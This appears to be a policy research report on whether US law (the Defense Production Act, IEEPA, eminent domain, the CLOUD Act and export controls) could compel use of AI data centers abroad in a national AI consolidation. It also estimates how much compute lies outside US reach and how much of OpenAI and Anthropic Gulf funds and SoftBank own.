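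An order to a parent company in the United States is a harder case. Suppose the government orders OpenAI to use the computing time it rents in Abu Dhabi for the project. Since *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), courts have asked where the conduct that a statute focuses on takes place. The government would argue that it takes place in California, because OpenAI schedules its jobs from there. Opposing counsel would reply that the order allocates machines, which are in the Gulf. No court seems to have decided this under the DPA. The government would have a stronger case if it ordered a quantity of computing time from OpenAI and let the company choose where to run the work. OpenAI could then run the project in Texas and move some of its ordinary customers' work to Abu Dhabi.

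Even inside the United States, the DPA does not let the government seize a data center. Title II once let the president requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to a history of the act by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The forced sale of compute in *AI 2027* would therefore require a broad reading of the law even for machines in Virginia. The act's criminal penalties are old and small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A large company would worry more about a court injunction than about the fine.

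Other seizure laws don't give the government clear power over a data center abroad. A provision reproduced by CustomsMobile lets a government agency take over and run a company's plant to produce "articles or materials" the government needs, but it is unclear whether computing time counts as either. The U.S. Code's *Procurement of Ships and Material During War* allows compulsory orders only in wartime, and defines "United States" as territory and waters under US jurisdiction.

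The DPA may also lapse soon. Congress had extended most of it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The current expiry date is probably 11 December 2026, the date in a draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A law with funding and extensions to that day followed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The act has lapsed before, in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts but existing ones continue, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone.

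A House committee has approved a bill, 41 to 0, that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but narrow the power to give priority orders. The president could use that power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Since the president declares national emergencies himself, this condition might not delay a determined president for long.

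### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, as long as the property or the person dealing in it is subject to US jurisdiction. IEEPA reaches farther than the DPA because it binds American companies' foreign branches, though usually not their separately incorporated subsidiaries. Violators face up to 20 years in prison.

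In 1979 President Carter froze Iranian deposits, including more than $5 billion held by American banks' branches abroad, mostly in London. The banks obeyed. After President Reagan froze Libyan assets in 1986, however, a Libyan bank sued Bankers Trust, an American bank, in London for money that included a deposit there. In 1987 the English court ruled that English law governed the London account and that the American freeze did not excuse nonpayment. It ordered Bankers Trust to pay about $292 million. The US Treasury then licensed the payment, so the bank did not have to break either country's law.

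IEEPA is more useful for blocking activity than for compelling it. The law lets the president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property, and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring banks to transfer Iranian assets. But an order to run a particular computing job would go much further. In February 2026 the Court held that the law's power to regulate imports doesn't include tariffs, which suggests it would be cautious about reading a power to commandeer computers into similarly general words.

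The president can confiscate foreign property outright only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from those he finds took part or helped. The UAE is an American partner that Iran has attacked, so this power would not cover G42's chips.

### Eminent domain

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay fair compensation when it does this. The power covers chips as well as land, but the president needs Congress's authorization to use it. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized without that authorization during the Korean War.

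An American court can order an owner within its jurisdiction to sign over a building or a rack of chips in Abu Dhabi, and punish a refusal as contempt, but it can't transfer ownership directly. If the owner signs, the host country must still recognize the transfer before the new owner can take possession.

The US government can sometimes get property abroad with the host country's help. After the Second World War, an American company bought surplus military equipment in the Philippines that turned out to include secret radar sets. At the US Army's request, the Philippine government agreed to block the equipment's export. In *Turney v. United States* (1953), a federal court held that the United States had in effect taken the equipment and owed compensation.

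Buying or expropriating the parent company at home may be easier for the US government than taking its foreign machines one by one. The government can reach the parent's shares, which carry control of its subsidiaries. Foreign courts have accepted this in at least some cases. In 1986 Britain's highest court let companies whose shares Spain had expropriated pursue trademarks and money in London. But announcing a takeover gives others time to react. Before France nationalized the bank Paribas in 1982, allied shareholders moved control of its Swiss subsidiary to a holding company in Geneva.

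### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018, often cited as proof that American law follows American cloud companies everywhere, applies only to data. In 2013 federal agents obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that existing law did not reach those emails, and Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Providers subject to US jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

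The government still needs a warrant or other legal process, usually for a criminal investigation. A prosecutor might obtain a customer's files or usage records from an American cloud company's site in Abu Dhabi, and conceivably a copy of a model that a suspect kept there. The act doesn't give anyone a right to computing time on the machine that holds the files. In a consolidation, the act might help investigators find out who had secretly trained a model abroad.

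### Export controls

Export controls are the one American power that applies to the chips themselves, regardless of who owns them, so they bind G42 as well as Microsoft. They cover American goods even after export, and many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Sending a controlled chip from the UAE to a third country is a re-export, which can require US permission, as can changing the chip's user or use within the UAE.

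License conditions can add limits on who may use the chips and for what, and can require reports. The Commerce Department can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, and Congress has exempted most such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Revoking a license stops chips that haven't shipped. Once chips are installed, the government can punish breaches of the original conditions and forbid resale or a new use, but it has a weaker case against an owner who keeps doing what the license allowed.

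If G42 broke the rules, the department could add it to the Entity List, a blacklist that would cut it off from new chips, spare parts and controlled software. Companies that knowingly serviced chips involved in a violation could also face penalties. A data center would keep running at first, but failed parts would be harder to replace and its chips would eventually become outdated.

Russian airlines have faced harsher restrictions of this kind. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia. The Commerce Department published lists of planes that had flown to Russia in breach of the rules and warned companies not to refuel or repair them. Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 planes leased from foreign owners, and many have kept flying inside the country with parts bought through third countries. The American rules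 made the planes less useful but could not force their return.

Export controls on chips have the same limit. Washington can use them to forbid a use, but not to take the chips or require a different use. The controls give Washington more leverage over future deliveries. Most of the chips planned for Abu Dhabi haven't been delivered, and the Commerce Department could ask for almost anything as a condition of the next license, including priority for a US government project. G42 could refuse if it thought the chips weren't worth the terms.

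### When the host state gives the opposite order

In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit to stop its French subsidiary from delivering truck trailers to Berliet, a French company that planned to send them to China, which was under an American embargo. Fruehauf owned about two-thirds of the subsidiary and held most of the seats on its board, so it had the power to comply. The French directors went to court, and a judge appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and complete the contract. The Paris appeals court upheld the appointment, citing the damages the company might owe and the more than 600 jobs at risk. The Treasury then dropped its demand, reasoning that Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

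The largest clash came in 1982. President Reagan wanted to delay a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe, and in June he extended American export controls to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. European governments refused to accept this. Britain ordered companies there to ignore the ban, and France used an emergency law to order Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, to ship compressors for the pipeline. When the compressors left port in August, the Commerce Department immediately cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology.

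The District Court in The Hague considered the legal question that September. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, had promised a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones (instruments that detect ground vibrations) bound for the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver them because of the American rules. The court held that Sensor was a Dutch company under a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States, so the United States did not have jurisdiction over it based on nationality. The court also rejected the argument that American security interests or effects within the United States justified the ban. It ordered Sensor to deliver or pay 10,000 guilders a day. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November.

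In each of these cases, the host state prevailed over a subsidiary that had goods ready to ship or could finish them alone. All three hosts were American allies, which is some reason to doubt that friendly relations would settle a dispute over compute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may be able to legally force companies to disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. An Emirati judge could put an administrator in charge of an American cloud company's local subsidiary, as the French judge did with Fruehauf's. The administrator would take over the local staff and contracts and have access to the building.

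### Compliance and control from a distance

Conflicts like these are rare, because American parent companies usually comply with Washington and their subsidiaries usually follow the parent's orders. The banks froze the Iranian deposits in 1979. Fruehauf and Dresser both tried to obey before a French court or minister intervened. A large cloud company has far more to lose in the United States than in the Gulf.

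An administrator who takes over a cloud company's local subsidiary may be able to do much less than one who takes over a trailer factory and can go on making trailers, because the cloud company can control the site from the United States. Its engineers there can withdraw passwords, stop jobs, delete model weights and end software updates. In an early example from the pipeline dispute, Dresser reportedly locked its French subsidiary out of a technical database on a computer in Pittsburgh.

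More recent cases involve office software. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. That July, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. So a local lawsuit can influence an American company even when the service is controlled from another country.

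Cutting off access still leaves a foreign owner such as G42 free to use the chips for something else. Redirecting the chips to the project is more useful to Washington and sometimes just as easy. OpenAI could schedule project jobs on a foreign cluster with its usual tools, and the host would probably see only electricity use and encrypted traffic. The host government might not find out until local customers complained about losing service. If it objected, it could cut the power or the fiber links.

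### An order for the cluster in Abu Dhabi

Suppose the president orders that the first phase of the Abu Dhabi cluster run only the national project's jobs. Assume G42 owns the chips and the building, Oracle operates the cloud through an Emirati subsidiary, and OpenAI rents all the computing time. The real contracts may differ.

The president first uses the Defense Production Act (DPA). Oracle's American parent and OpenAI are in the United States, so the government can deliver an order to them and punish them for ignoring it. They could challenge the order in court because it covers foreign machines, but they would more likely comply, and OpenAI would start giving its computing hours to the project. Oracle's Emirati subsidiary and G42 have no duty under the DPA, though the subsidiary would probably follow its parent's instructions. If OpenAI stops serving its customers in the UAE, the DPA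 might protect it from their claims in American courts, but an Emirati court could ignore that defense.

The president then declares an emergency under IEEPA. G42's ownership gives him the foreign interest that the law requires, so he can forbid OpenAI and Oracle to run anything but the project's jobs at the site, and both must obey. G42 still has no duty to run those jobs, but the president can threaten to freeze its property in the United States, where its cloud business operates GPUs. Freezing G42's assets would normally make it illegal for OpenAI to pay G42 rent, so the Treasury would have to license such dealings.

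The US government could take OpenAI's lease by eminent domain if it paid compensation, but G42 could refuse to accept a foreign government as its tenant, and the US could not take G42's chips. Under the CLOUD Act, OpenAI and Oracle might have to hand over data for an investigation, but the act would not require anyone to run a computing job.

Export controls are the only American legal power that puts real pressure on G42. The Commerce Department could try to change the license so that the chips may be used only for the project. Formally, this would ban every other use, but in practice it would come close to reserving the cluster for the United States. G42 would break American law if it ran other work, but it could still leave the machines idle, or rent them to the project because some income is better than none. It could also defy the restriction and risk losing future chips, a serious loss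 while most of the planned campus is unbuilt.

The UAE might then order G42 to keep serving Emirati customers. G42 would have to obey, and it is close to the Emirati leadership and so unlikely to resist. OpenAI could withdraw its models, and Oracle could end its support. The project would lose the cluster, and G42 would have about 100,000 chips with no American operator and poor prospects of replacing the chips. If the UAE does not intervene, the American order succeeds because OpenAI and Oracle obey it and G42 does not object.

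### The same order for a Microsoft site in Norway

Now suppose that Microsoft owns and operates a data center in Norway through a Norwegian subsidiary, unlike the Narvik site, where it is a tenant. The DPA still has no force in Norway, but the US government would send the order to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. Microsoft would control the chips, the software and most of the staff, and no foreign owner would have to agree.

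The Pentagon can also request priority delivery from companies in countries that have agreed to allow it. *Military assistance programs with other nations and international organizations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, listed Norway among those countries as of May 2025, but not the UAE. The regulation describes this assistance as informal, so a Norwegian company could decline.

Two of the other powers are weaker in Norway than in Abu Dhabi. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property. An American company's own chips might not meet that requirement, although the Norwegian subsidiary or its customers might have such an interest. American companies can generally send AI chips to Norway without individual licenses, so there would be no license conditions to tighten. But the government would hardly need either power as long as Microsoft obeyed. If the government bought Microsoft, it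 would also control the subsidiary that owns the chips, and could try to ship them to the United States.

Norway could still object. Its privacy rules would apply to customers' data, and a Norwegian court could order the subsidiary to honor its contracts, as the Dutch court ordered Sensor to do. The government could also use its own emergency laws. But to stop the project, the government would have to act openly against an ally, whereas in Abu Dhabi the owner of the chips could thwart the order just by switching them off.

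## What share of capacity would fall outside American legal reach?

About a tenth of the large-scale AI computing capacity outside China will probably be outside the United States in January 2028. Foreign companies will own the chips in a little more than half of that tenth, so an American order could bind only an American operator or tenant there, if there is one. Perhaps 2 percent of the total will have no American owner, operator or tenant. These figures are rough, and the share abroad could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. For the leading American AI companies alone, the share of computing capacity abroad is about 5 to 8 percent, nearly all of it in Abu Dhabi.

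### Choosing the denominator

The same data center can be a trivial or a substantial share of "AI compute", depending on what the total includes. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because installation takes time. About 16 million were in operation if chips come online one quarter after they are sold, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

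Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate is based on chip purchases, which don't show where the chips were installed, so a Microsoft chip in Norway counts the same as one in Iowa.

The leading AI companies use much less compute than American companies own. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic somewhat over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together they probably had fewer than 4 million. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but much of that serves cloud customers and runs the systems that choose ads and posts. If their AI labs used half, or about 15 percent of world compute, the five companies would have had at most 6.4 million of the 16 million H100e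 in operation.

Suppose the first phase of Stargate UAE, at 253,000 H100e, had already been running at that time:

| Denominator at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute in operation | 16 million | 1.6% |
| Compute owned by the five big American owners | 11.4 million | 2.2% |
| Compute used by the five leading AI companies | 6.4 million | 4% |
| Compute used by OpenAI | 1.7 million | 15% |

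(The second row assumes that the 71 percent applies to running chips as well as to purchased ones.)

The relevant row depends on the kind of consolidation. A merger of the AI companies brings in only the capacity they already use, so the foreign share is relatively high. If a president can also take over cloud capacity that now serves other customers, the project has much more domestic capacity and the foreign share is lower.

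The differences between the rows are also shrinking. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of compute roughly tripled that year. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two companies kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, their combined share of it would double in two and a half years. Much of the foreign capacity that has no leading American user today could have one by then.

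### Two earlier counts

The often-quoted figure of about 75 percent of capacity on American soil comes from Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, which put another 15 percent in China and about 10 percent elsewhere. Excluding China, 88 percent was in the United States and 12 percent was abroad. But the survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, included government and university machines, and predates the Abu Dhabi deal. Its figures are useful for early 2025 but a weak guide to what the leading companies will have in 2028.

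Richardson and colleagues gathered public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, including each project's announcement year, investment value and operator nationality. Few companies publish the computing capacity of their sites, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy for it.

American companies ran 18 percent of these projects but accounted for 48 percent of the investment value, so their average project was worth about four times as much as the average project run by others. Among projects that the researchers linked to AI, American companies ran 27 percent and accounted for 56 percent of the value. A count of foreign data centers therefore greatly understates the share of their capacity that American companies operate.

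The study does not identify the operator of a large share of the projects. Some of those operators must be American, so the 48 percent figure is more likely to be too low than too high. But money is a poor measure of AI compute. An announced investment may cover ten years of spending and may pay for land, buildings and ordinary servers. The data also end in 2024. Stargate UAE, Humain's plans, Narvik and Google's hub in Visakhapatnam all came in 2025. Several have foreign owners, unlike the American cloud regions that probably dominate the older figures.

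A data center's operator and its users can also come from different countries. Microsoft may run a cloud region in Europe entirely for European banks, and it rents the site in Narvik from a foreign company. The study therefore helps show which companies Washington could give orders to, but it can't show how much frontier compute is abroad.

### The largest sites, by country

The best current source is Epoch AI's data on large AI data centers. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, share a chip owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. In late November 2026 it covered 99 such sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, which could draw 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. Fifteen of the sites were in Texas, far more than in any foreign country.

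Globaia (2026) published a copy of the data from early September, which gives each site's country, owner, known users and projected growth. The table leaves out three sites in China, which belong to Alibaba, Huawei and the data center company VNET.

| Country | Site | Chip owner | User | H100e, September 2026 | H100e, January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | 0 | 2,021,000 |
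| Malaysia | Nusajaya | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 282,000 | 584,000 |
| Portugal | Sines | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 | 541,000 |
| Norway | Narvik | Nscale (likely) | Microsoft (likely) | 0 | 265,000 |
| United Kingdom | Waltham Cross | Google | Perhaps Google DeepMind | 124,000 | 124,000 |
| Indonesia | Batam | Oracle (likely) | Undisclosed | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| Norway | Øvrebø | CoreWeave | Perhaps OpenAI | 51,000 | 51,000 |
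| Australia | Melbourne | Firmus | Undisclosed | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| All foreign sites | | | | 619,000 | 3,716,000 |
| United States | | | | 13,046,000 | 47,666,000 |
| Foreign share | | | | 4.5% | 7.2% |

The foreign share is slightly lower when measured by IT power, at 4.1 percent in September 2026 and 6.7 percent in January 2028, because the sites planned for Abu Dhabi, Portugal and Norway would have newer chips that do more computation per watt.

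For late November, a similar calculation gives 3 to 5 percent. Subtracting about 630 MW for the Chinese sites leaves 15.1 GW. The six foreign sites that were running in September had 516 MW, or 3.4 percent of that total. An expansion at Nusajaya, which Epoch AI expected in October, would bring them to 749 MW, or 5 percent. Epoch AI now also lists a site at Kempas, in Malaysia, which would raise the share slightly.

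The foreign capacity that exists today is small, and more than half of it has no known American owner or user. The 2028 figures differ mainly because of Stargate UAE, which would be about 1 percent of the tracked total when its first phase opens and about 4 percent at its full gigawatt. That gigawatt is more than half of all the foreign capacity in the table.

Four percent of the total would still be a very large amount of computing power. The biggest AI data center today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, and OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The finished cluster in Abu Dhabi would be larger than either, though Meta's site in Louisiana should by then be twice its size. A US project pooling chips would therefore lose little capacity without the four percent, but a rival could train a frontier model with it.

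The projections for 2028 probably understate the foreign share a little. The Globaia copy assumes that a site grows steadily between Epoch AI's dated estimates, so a site due to open at the end of 2028 already counts as more than half complete in January. This affects several of the largest American sites, including Stargate sites in Michigan, Wisconsin and Texas and most of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Counting only buildings that Epoch AI expects to be finished by January would remove at least 9 million H100e from the American total and nothing from the foreign total, raising the foreign share to about 9 percent.

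### The same sites, by user and by owner

OpenAI has by far the most at stake abroad. Stargate UAE would be between an eighth and a fifth of the tracked compute that OpenAI uses in January 2028, depending on how many of the sites it shares with Microsoft are counted. OpenAI's own forecasts imply a smaller share. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, an example Epoch AI gives, a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about 8 percent of the total. The estimates may differ because Epoch AI hasn't yet found some sites, or because OpenAI is optimistic.

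The sites that Epoch AI assigns to Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta are in the United States. Together with OpenAI's, they total at least 26 million H100e in January 2028, and Stargate UAE is at most 8 percent of that. Google's capacity is harder to count because Epoch AI can only guess which Google sites Google DeepMind uses. Including all of Google's sites lowers the foreign share to between 5 and 6 percent. If Microsoft also counts as a leading AI company, the Sines and Narvik sites are included and the share rises by about two percentage points.

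Foreign companies would own some of the compute in the United States. SoftBank owns the chips planned for two Stargate sites in Ohio and Texas, which would have nearly 2 million H100e in January 2028. G42's cloud business has a smaller site in New York State, and the Dutch company Nebius has one in New Jersey. Together, the four sites would hold about 4 percent of the tracked total, about the same share as Abu Dhabi.

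The chip owner is undisclosed for another tenth of the tracked compute, all of it in the United States. Most of this compute is at a campus that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Not knowing the owner matters much less here than it would abroad, because American orders bind any owner on American soil.

### An estimate in four tiers

For a consolidation, the useful way to divide capacity is by who could receive an American order and carry it out. The estimate below covers large-scale AI compute outside China in January 2028, regardless of who uses it.

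| Tier | Whom an American order could bind | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On American soil | Everyone at the site | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| Abroad, American owner and operator | The owner, through its US parent | 0.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Abroad, foreign owner, American operator or tenant | The operator or tenant, but not the owner | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Abroad, neither | Nobody directly, apart from export controls on the chips | 0.1% | 2% | 3% |

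The middle column is based on the table of sites. Google, Oracle and CoreWeave own the chips at Waltham Cross, Batam and Øvrebø, and these sites make up 0.5 percent of tracked capacity. Stargate UAE, Sines and Narvik, which have foreign owners and American users, make up 5.5 percent. Nusajaya and Melbourne, which have no known American party, make up 1.2 percent. The remaining 92.8 percent is in the United States.

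But the tracked sites had only roughly half of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, about 6.9 million H100e of the 12 to 16 million in operation. Epoch AI looks for very large sites, so the rest is probably in smaller ones, such as the cloud regions that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have in dozens of countries. Smaller sites are more likely than gigawatt campuses to be abroad.

There is no good count of this untracked half. The middle column assumes that 12 percent of it is abroad, the share in the 2025 survey without China, and that American companies own and operate 56 percent of that foreign part, the figure for AI projects by value in the 775-project study. American-run capacity abroad is then 6.7 percent of the untracked half. The other 5.3 percent has foreign operators. There is no data on how much of it has American tenants, so the calculation splits it evenly between capacity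 with American tenants and capacity without them, about 2.6 percent each.

Averaging the two halves gives the middle column:

- On American soil: (92.8 + 88) ÷ 2 = 90.4 percent.
- Abroad with an American owner and operator: (0.5 + 6.7) ÷ 2 = 3.6 percent.
- Abroad with a foreign owner and an American operator or tenant: (5.5 + 2.6) ÷ 2 = 4.1 percent.
- Abroad with neither: (1.2 + 2.6) ÷ 2 = 1.9 percent.

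Weighting the halves equally may give the tracked sites too much weight. If world compute triples in both 2026 and 2027, those sites would hold a third to a half of it by January 2028. Giving them a weight of one third raises the total abroad from 9.6 to 10.4 percent, a small change given the other uncertainties.

The low column counts only the tracked sites and assumes that building abroad goes badly, with Stargate UAE stopping at 200 MW and the second building at Sines not ready. It also leaves out Nusajaya on the assumption that its users are Chinese, which is quite possible because its developer, DayOne, began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS. That leaves about 850,000 H100e abroad, out of 48.5 million. This is close to a minimum, because American cloud companies certainly have some AI chips in smaller foreign sites.

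The high column assumes that building abroad goes well. It adds these announced projects to the tracked sites:

- With an American owner: Google's gigawatt in Visakhapatnam and the 100 MW that AWS plans in South Korea.
- With a foreign owner: xAI's 500 MW with Humain, Humain's 50 MW for its unnamed American customer, OpenAI's 100 MW with Tata, the remaining 138 MW at Narvik, and 150,000 chips for AWS and Humain.

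At about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, the rate Epoch AI expects for the later buildings in Abu Dhabi, these projects come to roughly 4.5 million H100e. This total assumes that each of the 150,000 chips performs like a GB300. The projects would raise the foreign share of the large sites to almost 15 percent. The high column also doubles the foreign share of the untracked half, from 12 to 24 percent, so the average across the two halves is a little over 19 percent.

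Humain has started slowly and OpenAI has withdrawn from foreign sites, so it is unlikely that all of this will happen by January 2028. The middle column is more reasonable for planning, though it contains several guesses.

How much capacity falls outside American legal reach depends on what the government wants. If it wants computing time, then in principle only the capacity with neither an American operator nor an American tenant is out of reach, about 2 percent. If it wants the chips themselves, the foreign-owned chips that Americans use are also out of reach, which raises the share to about 6 percent. If it wants control that no host state could interrupt, all capacity abroad is out of reach, about 10 percent.

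Most of the 2 percent isn't frontier compute, because the leading American companies don't use it. A project that only combines what those companies have now would lose nothing without it. The 2 percent matters to a government that wants to prevent training outside the project, because no American company could refuse to run a job there.

### The missing data that matter most

The answer depends most on where the untracked half of capacity is. Every 10% of that half that is abroad adds five percentage points to the total. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing how many AI chips they have in each country. They publish lists of their cloud regions, but a region may have anywhere from a few hundred AI chips to a hundred thousand.

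Construction delays can raise or lower the foreign share. If Stargate UAE stays at 200 MW through January 2028, the foreign share of the tracked sites falls from 7.2 to 3.9 percent, and the middle estimate for all compute falls from about 10 to 8 percent. If the foreign sites open on time but the American ones add only half the capacity that Epoch AI expects between September 2026 and January 2028, the foreign share of the tracked sites rises to 11 percent. Shortages of grid power and equipment make American delays quite likely, and the Gulf projects have also been delayed.

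The Stargate UAE contracts affect how capacity is divided among the tiers, but not the total. If Oracle turned out to own the chips, almost 4 percent of the tracked compute would count as American-owned instead of foreign-owned. In the middle estimate, foreign-owned capacity with American users would fall from 4 to about 2 percent.

Nusajaya's classification is also uncertain, but it matters less because the site makes up about 1 percent of the tracked total in January 2028. If an American company rents it, it belongs with Sines and Narvik. If ByteDance or another Chinese company rents it, it should be excluded from the estimate, leaving almost no tracked sites in the tier with no American party.

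## How much of the American AI companies and their data centers do Gulf funds and SoftBank own?

SoftBank owns about 13 percent of OpenAI. No Gulf fund appears to own more than a few percent of any leading American AI company, though foreign investors own a much larger share of the buildings and power plants that those companies rent. Since foreign owners must follow American orders in the United States, their investment could limit a consolidation only indirectly. Some AI companies have promised to pay for far more computing than their revenue covers, and SoftBank and the Gulf funds are among the few investors that can provide billions of dollars at a time.

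### SoftBank and MGX in OpenAI

SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI since September 2024. It agreed to the last $30 billion in February 2026, in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), and paid it in three equal parts by October. It bought preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of ordinary shares if a company is sold or wound up, and which will turn into ordinary shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange. At the end of September SoftBank valued shares that had cost it $54.6 billion at $99.6 billion, according to Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*

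SoftBank's 13 percent stake in OpenAI is large enough that it would often come with a board seat. But SoftBank can't elect any directors, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint and remove all of them. SoftBank probably receives detailed financial information, since it revalues the stake every quarter. It may also be able to veto changes that would harm its own class of shares, a common right for preferred shareholders, but that would do more to protect the price of its shares than to stop a deal.

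Two state governments have clearer rights over OpenAI than SoftBank does. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. If the federal government presented a consolidation as a security matter, the directors could argue that they weren't allowed to weigh SoftBank's returns.

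MGX, the fund that Mubadala and G42 founded, has invested in OpenAI repeatedly. It has not published the size of its stake, but public figures suggest a rough limit. In the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in the spring of 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The remaining $12 billion buys 1.4 percent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, and MGX was only one of five co-leads for that part. MGX also bought shares earlier at lower prices, including a "major investment" at a valuation of $300 billion (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025), but a total stake above 3 percent would still be surprising.

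### Sovereign funds in Anthropic

Funds from Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Singapore have bought into Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined a $13 billion round in September 2025 and both larger rounds that followed, according to Zawya. GIC, one of Singapore's two big state investors, led the $30 billion round in February 2026 with the American firm Coatue, and co-led the $65 billion round in May. Temasek, Singapore's other big state investor, and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the significant participants in the May round, according to GIC (2026). MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in a sale that raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

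MGX has disclosed its profit on Anthropic but not what percentage of the company it owns. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that its stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, so the gain alone equals 1.1 percent of the company. The size of the whole stake depends on when MGX bought. If it bought everything in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, its shares would have roughly quadrupled and the stake would be about 1.5 percent. If it bought everything in May, at $965 billion, its shares would have gained about 70 percent and the stake would be nearly 3 percent. A fair guess is that the stake is between 1.5 and 3 percent.

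These shares carry few votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to go public, describes a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, held by the seven co-founders' company. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors. Ordinary Class A shares have one vote each, and the shares of "strategic business partners" mostly have none. These partners include Amazon, which owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

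If MGX owns 2 percent of the company in Class A shares, and nonvoting shares make up 30 percent of the total, then MGX holds 2/70 of the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes, or 1.4 percent. The founders can outvote all the funds combined. Any private right to information has also lost most of its value since the listing, because Anthropic must now publish its accounts.

### Anthropic's reasons for accepting Gulf money

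Anthropic was more selective about investors in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake of nearly 8 percent in the company. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The shares had no votes, so the objection can't have been about control of the board. Anthropic did not rule out Abu Dhabi, and a company owned by Mubadala became the largest buyer, at about $500 million.

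Hussain Sajwani, an Emirati property developer, bought FTX's Anthropic shares for $50 million the same year and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If Mubadala kept its shares and they rose as much, they would be worth about $30 billion, or 1.7 percent of Anthropic. Mubadala's shares can't be part of the stake that MGX reported, because MGX's entire gain is smaller than that amount. Abu Dhabi's combined share could therefore be 3 to 5 percent, but Mubadala may have sold its shares.

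In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He accepted that the returns would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that a business can hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from it.

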